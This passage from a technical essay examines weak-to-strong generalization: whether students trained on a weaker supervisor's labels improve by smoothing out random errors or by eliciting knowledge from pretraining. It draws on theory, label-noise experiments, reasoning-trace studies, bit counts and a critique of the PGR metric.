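Medvedev and colleagues (2025) prove that students can beat their supervisors in random-feature networks, where the hidden layer is random and fixed and only the output layer is trained. Awano and Suzuki cite the paper as a theoretical account of why early stopping prevents a student from overfitting to its supervisor. These networks have no pretraining, so the gain can't come from stored knowledge. The theory assumes, however, that the fixed features suit the task. If they responded more strongly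 to the supervisor's errors than to the correct pattern, stopping early would preserve the errors.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves a similar result for a student that learns its own features. In Awano and Suzuki's setup, the supervisor is a linear convolutional network and the student is a two-layer nonlinear one, again without pretraining. If training stops at the right time, the student gives the correct answer for every training input, including those the supervisor mislabeled. The proof requires a particular kind of artificial data, and it shows only that a good stopping time exists, not how to find it without correct labels.

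### How students copy their supervisors

The experiments by Burns and colleagues show much of what these theories predict. When a student trained to predict human preferences was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the point of highest true accuracy typically added about 5 points to PGR. On the language tasks, it added 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 compared with stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out data. Nobody could use this method in practice, because finding the stopping point requires correct labels.

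Ordinary overfitting happens when a model memorises individual examples it has seen many times. Here, accuracy on new questions fell before the student had seen any example twice, which suggests it was learning how its supervisor went wrong. This fits the idea that students learn the correct pattern first and the errors later. It also means the supervisor's errors had a pattern, unlike the independent errors in the first row of the table of bird photographs.

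Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. A perfectly accurate student would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, so these students were copying some of the mistakes. The confidence loss reduced this copying. In a few of the cases where the loss helped most, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor's labels it had trained on.

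Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones from limited data. A supporter of the elicitation reading would add that larger models have more knowledge and so have better alternatives to the supervisor's answers. Both explanations fit the language results. In chess, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors, but with the smallest supervisors they were barely more accurate than smaller students. A student that disagrees with its supervisor may therefore be choosing a different bad move rather than correcting a mistake.

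The most direct test of smoothing used frozen features from a model in the GPT-4 family on a set of science questions. The student was a linear classifier that could use all the features. Burns and colleagues gave it several kinds of weak labels:

- **Errors it could copy.** The supervisor was another linear classifier that used only some of the same features, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student improved very little on its supervisor.
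- **Random errors.** Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until their accuracy matched that of the linear supervisors. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
- **A mixture.** They added random errors to the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

When the labels contained a mixture of random and systematic errors, the student removed the random ones and kept the systematic ones, which clearly shows smoothing. The student's features were the same in every case, so changes in its features can't explain the different gains.

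Burns and colleagues then compared several patterns of error on three language tasks, keeping label accuracy the same, and found that PGR varied enormously. The student often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but when they came from an actual weak model, it often improved and then began copying them. It copied the errors much sooner when they were on the longest questions. They warn that random errors may be very different from the mistakes people would make when supervising more capable models.

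### What the elicitation side can reply

Supporters of the elicitation reading can argue from the same results that smoothing alone doesn't explain enough of the gains. If the supervisor's errors were mostly random, standard remedies for noisy labels should have helped. Burns and colleagues found that a loss designed to tolerate label noise did no better than ordinary cross-entropy. They also trained students to answer consistently when a question was rephrased, and saw no improvement on a selection of language datasets. That consistency is close to the robustness that Lang and colleagues' theory requires. Both trials were preliminary, and the evidence is mixed because the confidence loss, which did help, also resembles older methods for noisy labels.

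Their stronger reply is that smoothing depends on which inputs the student treats as similar, and a language model learns this in pretraining. Suppose the supervisor labels every heron in flight a stork, and 30% of the photographs show herons in flight. If the student groups photographs by the bird's posture, it will copy every mistake. If it groups them by species, the same systematic errors are a minority in the heron group, and the student will correct them.

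Lang and colleagues make a similar point with their film reviews. A student that only counts words could rely entirely on "incredible" and "horrible". It would fit the weak labels perfectly, repeat the supervisor's mistakes and do no better than chance on reviews with neither word. The student built on SentenceBERT did better because its pretrained representation captured more of a review's meaning. Even their measurement of expansion relied on pretrained models, since they used a paraphrase model and GPT-4 to generate neighbouring reviews. Charikar and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, because pretraining on less data turned the student's gain into a loss.

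The random-feature results show that a student can gain without pretraining, but not that pretraining is unimportant for GPT-4. A random network may happen to learn a simple artificial pattern faster than it learns the errors. It's much less likely to group two film reviews together because they express the same opinion in different words.

### Useful representations and stored answers

This reply is convincing, but it changes what the elicitation reading claims. A model has *stored answers* if it could answer the questions once the task was clear. It has a *useful representation* if its features make the answers easy to learn, for example by grouping inputs that have the same answer. The student with the bird photographs has a useful representation but no stored answers, since it learned the names from the supervisor's labels. The same is true of the DINO image models that Burns and colleagues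 trained on labels from AlexNet.

Burns and colleagues infer from a strong model's "good representations" of a task that the supervisor only has to elicit what the model already knows. Similarly, Charikar and colleagues write that the supervisors with the largest misfit are the best at eliciting what a strong model already knows. But their theorem requires only that the student's features can express the correct function, not that the student learned that function before seeing the weak labels.

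The theories separate the two ideas because their assumptions state exactly what the student starts with. Medvedev and colleagues' students have no pretraining, while pretraining narrows Awano and Suzuki's student's search for the answer without supplying it.

The language experiments don't separate the ideas nearly as well, because GPT-4 may have had both useful representations and many of the answers. The prompting results provide a partial check. Small and medium-sized models did much better after fine-tuning on weak labels with the confidence loss than with five correct examples in a prompt, which suggests that their representations were useful even though they couldn't readily produce the answers. But smaller models are also worse at learning from prompts, so five examples may not have brought out answers they already had. A cleaner experiment would train two students on the same weak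 labels. Both would have equally good representations of the task, but only one would have had the answers in its pretraining text.

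## Which claims of the hypothesis carry over to weak labels

Burns and colleagues' argument depends only on the knowledge claim, but all three of the hypothesis's claims lead to predictions about training on weak labels. A claim that holds for chat assistants may fail in that setting.

| Claim | Prediction for a student trained on weak labels | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Style claim | The labels mainly teach the student what kind of answer to give | The gain depends on which label goes with which question |
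| Small-data claim | A few weak labels do nearly as well as many | Accuracy keeps rising as the labels increase |
| Knowledge claim | The student could already produce the correct answers that the labels lack | A student whose pretraining lacked the answers gains just as much |

### Recognising a task and learning one

The style claim can explain little in most of the weak-to-strong experiments. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained classifiers with a fixed two-way output, so a student can't score higher by sounding friendlier or formatting its answer better. Chess is a partial exception, because the model writes out its move and could lose points for bad notation.

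Labels can still teach a student which question to answer. A film review and two unnamed outputs don't indicate whether a model should judge the reviewer's opinion, the quality of the writing or the genre of the film. Wen and colleagues' model failed for this reason when nothing indicated that they preferred poems containing the word "sun". The choice of question is separate from both format and knowledge about films or poems.

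In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a model can do this, task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model works out which familiar task the examples belong to and then relies on its pretraining. It needs typical inputs and typical labels, but not which label goes with which input. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs.

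They separated the two by changing the labels in prompts for 16 classification datasets:

- **Gold.** The examples have correct labels, so both abilities can help.
- **Random.** The examples have ordinary labels such as "positive" and "negative", assigned at random. Only recognition can help.
- **Abstract.** Numbers, letters or symbols consistently replace the ordinary labels, and the prompt doesn't describe the task. This tests learning.

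With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the models got larger or the prompts got longer. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models learned little, but large ones improved with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones.

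In Pan and colleagues' experiments, task learning grew with model size, while task recognition showed no similar growth. This complicates one argument for elicitation, that larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language tasks because they already knew more. They may instead have learned more from the labels. The comparison isn't conclusive, because random labels may influence large models more than small ones, which would hide any improvement in recognition.

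On the language tasks, students with better supervisors recovered more of the performance gap. If weak labels only helped a student recognise its task, their accuracy should hardly matter as long as they indicated the right task. Either the students learned something from how questions were paired with labels, or the less accurate labels indicated a slightly different task, such as predicting what a small model would say.

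In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) put a few labelled examples in the prompt and also fine-tuned the model. It made little difference whether the examples in the prompt had correct or weak labels, but correct labels mattered a great deal in fine-tuning. Adding the examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same labelling cost, probably because they made the task more salient. The fine-tuning labels seem to have done more than help the model recognise the task.

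Recognition alone is also not enough for a fine-tuned classifier. In a prompt, the words "positive" and "negative" give a lot of information about the task. A new two-way output has no words attached to it, so the student needs some correctly labeled examples even to learn which output means yes.

The boundary between the two abilities is not sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be matching it to a concept from pretraining, which would be a more advanced kind of recognition. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger. The balance between the two abilities may therefore depend on how a model was pretrained as well as on its size.

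### Reasoning traces from weaker models

Format can matter more when the supervisor supplies a full worked solution, or reasoning trace. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on traces from smaller Qwen2.5 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In different runs, they kept all the traces, only those with the right answer, or only those with a wrong one. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

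| Student and teacher | Teacher | Student before training | All traces | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B, taught by 1.5B | 59.0% | 60.2% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 70.2% |
| 14B, taught by 7B | 77.8% | 62.2% | 78.8% | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| 32B, taught by 14B | 80.6% | 60.4% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Training only on traces with wrong answers worked nearly as well as training on the full set. In the first row, the student scored 11 points higher than its teacher after training only on traces where the teacher's answer was wrong.

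The other two rows are less impressive. Those teachers were smaller than their students, but reinforcement learning had already made them far more accurate, so the students improved mostly by catching up to them. A teacher less accurate than its student could do harm. When the Math-7B student trained on all the traces of a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 32.2%, its accuracy fell from 60.2% to 52.0%. Training only on the traces with right answers raised it to 69.2%, but a weak supervisor may not know which answers are right.

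The form of the traces mattered more than the teacher's accuracy. On AMC, a US school maths competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning teacher scored 27.5%, while a 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning training scored 42.5%. Yet the Math-7B student scored 71.2% on MATH-500 when trained on the smaller teacher's traces and 67.2% when trained on the larger one's. This is some evidence for the style claim, if working through a problem at length counts as style.

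The Math-7B student's starting score also helps explain its gain. According to the follow-up to *Spurious Rewards*, a meaningless prompt alone raised the same model's score on this benchmark by 19.4%. Training on the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's correct traces raised it by 18.8 points. Much of that gain may therefore not have required learning any new mathematics.

A trace with a wrong answer can also contain a correct method. In one of Yuan, Xiao and colleagues' examples, the task is to count certain sequences of sets and give the last digit of the total. The weak teacher finds the right formula but takes the last digit of 5¹⁰ to be 0 instead of 5. The untrained student uses a wrong formula and writes Python code for the calculation. After training, the student uses the teacher's approach and gets the arithmetic right. The student may already have been able to use this method before training,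 or it may have learned from the teacher how to approach this kind of problem.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tried to separate the structure of a reasoning trace from its content. They altered 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview in various ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The experiment shows which features of a trace a student needs, though it was not weak-to-strong training, because QwQ was more accurate than the student. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks.

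| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Replaced by traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits made random | 62.0% |
| All digits made random | 2.7% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The model still improved when its training traces contained a surprising amount of false arithmetic, but not when their steps were out of order. After training on shuffled traces, it imitated the vocabulary of careful reasoning without reasoning carefully, and began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" before there was anything to reconsider. Removing those words from the traces lowered its score by only about 3 points.

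Li and colleagues conclude that content has little effect, but the collapse to 2.7% shows that this isn't entirely true. The order of the steps isn't factual knowledge, but it is more than layout, because each step has to follow from the ones before it. Their results therefore support the elicitation claim better than the style claim. They also found that fine-tuning on long traces from DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as letting the model answer 2 to 16 times before fine-tuning and choosing the best answer with a perfect checker. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved less than 10% of one hard benchmark even with eight attempts, improved only slightly after fine-tuning.

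None of this can explain the gains on the language tasks, however, because a yes-or-no label contains no steps to put in order and no example of how a student could check its work.

### How much a weak label is worth

LIMA's 1,000 examples were full answers that people had carefully written or chosen. A weak label is a single yes or no that may be wrong, so training on 1,000 of them is unlikely to achieve as much.

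A rough count in bits gives an idea of the difference. Suppose that a supervisor labels 10,000 questions, half of which have yes as the correct answer. Each label is right with probability a, independently of the others. The labels then carry this much information about the correct answers:

information = 10,000 × [1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)]

| Accuracy of the labels | Bits about the correct answers | Labels needed to match 1,000 correct ones |
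|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 75% | about 1,890 | about 5,300 |
| 60% | about 290 | about 34,400 |

At 75% accuracy, the other 8,110 bits describe the supervisor's mistakes, so a student that memorised every label would learn more than four times as much information about those mistakes as about the correct labels.

Even so, 1,890 bits may be plenty if the student only has to identify the task. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, a 4,358-bit program brought OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on school maths, and the script itself probably took up most of those bits.

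The count omits the questions, which a student can also learn from, as Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling students did from unrated conversations. It also treats every label as a yes or no, whereas the weak labels on the language tasks were probabilities. If a supervisor assigns 95% probability to half its labels and 55% to the rest, and is right at those rates, its labels are 75% accurate overall. But they carry about 3,600 bits, nearly twice as many as yes-or-no labels of the same accuracy, because the probabilities indicate which labels are more reliable.

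Systematic errors are a bigger problem for the count. If the 10,000 questions fall into 100 equal groups, and each group has a 25% chance of having all its labels wrong, then a list of the wrong groups would take about 81 bits. In principle, the labels therefore carry more than 9,900 bits about the correct answers. But without that list, a student can't distinguish the good groups from the bad ones and will probably stay at about 75%. A strong model with some stored knowledge of the subject might identify which groups looked wrong and so supply the missing 81 bits. Stored knowledge would be most valuable for errors like these, where smoothing doesn't help.

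Mallen and Belrose measured the trade-off between label quantity and quality in real models. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a weak label $0.10. They fine-tuned the student, the Llama-3 8B base model, first on weak labels from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and then on correct labels. For each budget, they looked for the mixture of labels that gave the highest average accuracy over three yes-or-no language tasks.

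| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, buying only weak labels worked best, because a few dozen correct ones were not enough to train on. A mixture worked best with a medium budget, and only correct labels with a large one. If the whole $257 was spent on labels, the best mixture contained roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones.

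These results count against the small-data claim. The 170 weak labels that $17 buys brought the student only 10 points above guessing. Accuracy was still rising at the largest budget, when all the labels were correct. The confidence loss that helped Burns and colleagues' largest students didn't help this one, which is consistent with their finding that it slightly hurt smaller students.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after ten labels, but its earlier post-training may have made MMLU especially easy for it, so its result is weak evidence about base models.

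The GPT-4o-mini result also shows that more labels can't always make up for less accurate ones. The weak labels in this experiment were 70.2% accurate. By the bit count, ten of them are worth about 1.2 correct labels and cost the same as one, so they should have been slightly better value. Yet Mallen and Belrose could not find a budget at which weak labels were worth buying for GPT-4o-mini. A model that needs only ten examples has little use for more, and errors in the examples can mislead it. So the small-data claim may hold for a very capable model with correct labels but fail for the same model with weak ones.

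### Separating pretraining from tuning

Mallen and Belrose admit that it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches one. They still describe their results as elicitation, because training on a few dozen or a few hundred questions often helped a model answer new questions on unrelated subjects. They think pretraining had already given the model an approximate way to get from questions to correct answers.

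This argument works well for questions of fact. The label on a question about volcanoes contains no information about the Treaty of Versailles. If training on volcano questions helps a model answer questions about the treaty, the model must already have had the historical facts. Smoothing can't supply them either, since averaging over labels on other facts won't reveal a missing one. The argument is weaker for tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, which they also used. One rule of grammar covers many sentences, so a model could learn the rule from the labels.

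Another way to test the knowledge claim is to take the pretraining from one model and the tuning from another. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) introduced a method for this called emulated fine-tuning. At each token, it starts with the large base model's log-probabilities and adds the change that fine-tuning made to a small model:

combined score = large base + (small tuned − small base)

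The large model's weights never change, so it can't learn anything from the fine-tuning data. The paper reports that using a larger model for the pretraining part mainly made the answers more factual, while using one for the tuning part mainly made them more helpful. The knowledge claim predicts the first result. The second suggests that tuning a large model does something that tuning a small one doesn't, so tuning may not be quite as superficial as the hypothesis implies.

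Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", and the large base model gives "yes" a probability of 20%. Fine-tuning raises the small model's probability of "yes" from 50% to 60%. Adding this change in log-odds to the large model raises its probability of "yes" to only 27%, so it still answers correctly. If fine-tuning had raised the small model's probability to 95%, the combined probability would be 83%, and the answer would be wrong. The large model's knowledge can therefore outweigh a small shift toward the wrong answer, but not a very large one.

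Later methods use the same arithmetic to transfer reasoning. *RAST* (2025) takes the change that reinforcement learning produced in a small model and applies it to a large one. In its example, this makes the large model more likely to write "instead", which can redirect an argument, but does not affect an ordinary continuation such as "of". *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the method to questions about images. It is motivated by the view that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning the base model was already capable of, much as Yue and colleagues concluded.

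*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) uses a small model to get a large one to write long chains of reasoning. Performance improved further when the small model was first trained to correct the large model's errors. This is a less clear case of elicitation, because the small model may be supplying corrections as well as a way of reasoning.

These methods resemble weak-to-strong learning more closely than LIMA does. In both, a small tuned model passes on what it has learned, as labels in weak-to-strong learning and as a change in probabilities in emulated fine-tuning. If the combined model is more accurate than the small tuned model, the extra accuracy must depend on the large model's pretraining, because the large model contributes nothing else.

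Emulated fine-tuning still uses the small model on every new question, whereas a weak-to-strong student answers on its own, so it must have learned something from the labels. Emulated fine-tuning can therefore show that a large model's pretraining is enough to improve on a small model's answers, but not that a student trained on weak labels improves in the same way.

### Why PGR can't decide the matter

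The strong ceiling may well reflect some new learning. If it does, PGR does not measure how much of the strong model's existing knowledge the weak labels brought out.

Suppose again that the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, so that PGR is 0.5. These three scores could arise in very different ways:

| Accuracy the strong model's prior knowledge would support | How the student reached 75% | How the ceiling model reached 90% |
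|---|---|---|
| 90% | It used only part of what it knew | It used everything it knew |
| 75% | It used everything it knew | It also learned 15 points' worth from correct labels |
| 60% | It learned 15 points' worth from weak labels | It learned 30 points' worth from correct labels |

PGR is 0.5 in every row, even though the weak labels brought out all the relevant knowledge in the second row and nothing beyond the supervisor's level in the third. A PGR of 1 would be no more decisive, since the weak labels might have taught the student the same things that the correct labels taught the ceiling model.

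The ceiling also depends on the training procedure and the amount of data. It rose when Burns and colleagues trained their reward models on unrated conversations first. If adding correct labels raises the ceiling from 82% to 87%, the PGR of a student at 75% with a supervisor at 60% falls from 0.68 to 0.56, although the student hasn't changed.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues had a similar problem with their version of PGR, which uses a student trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling. On AMC, their Math-7B student scored 62.5% and the ceiling scored 57.5%, for a PGR of 117%. The difference was only two questions on a 40-question test. Still, a student can't recover more than all of its knowledge, so the ceiling clearly didn't measure everything the student knew.

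Their measure, like PGR, can also hide a loss. The Math-7B student got worse at MATH-500 after training on its weakest teacher's traces, but it still counted as recovering 41% of the gap because that teacher scored so low.

A better comparison would include the strong model's accuracy before training and an estimate of its knowledge from a method that adds no outside answers. Wen and colleagues' self-made labels come close to such a method on TruthfulQA, where they did almost as well as correct labels. The estimate would be only a lower limit, since the model may know things the method fails to bring out. If a student trained on weak labels scored no higher than that limit, its gain would not require new learning. If it scored higher, the weak labels might have taught it something or brought out knowledge that the other method missed.
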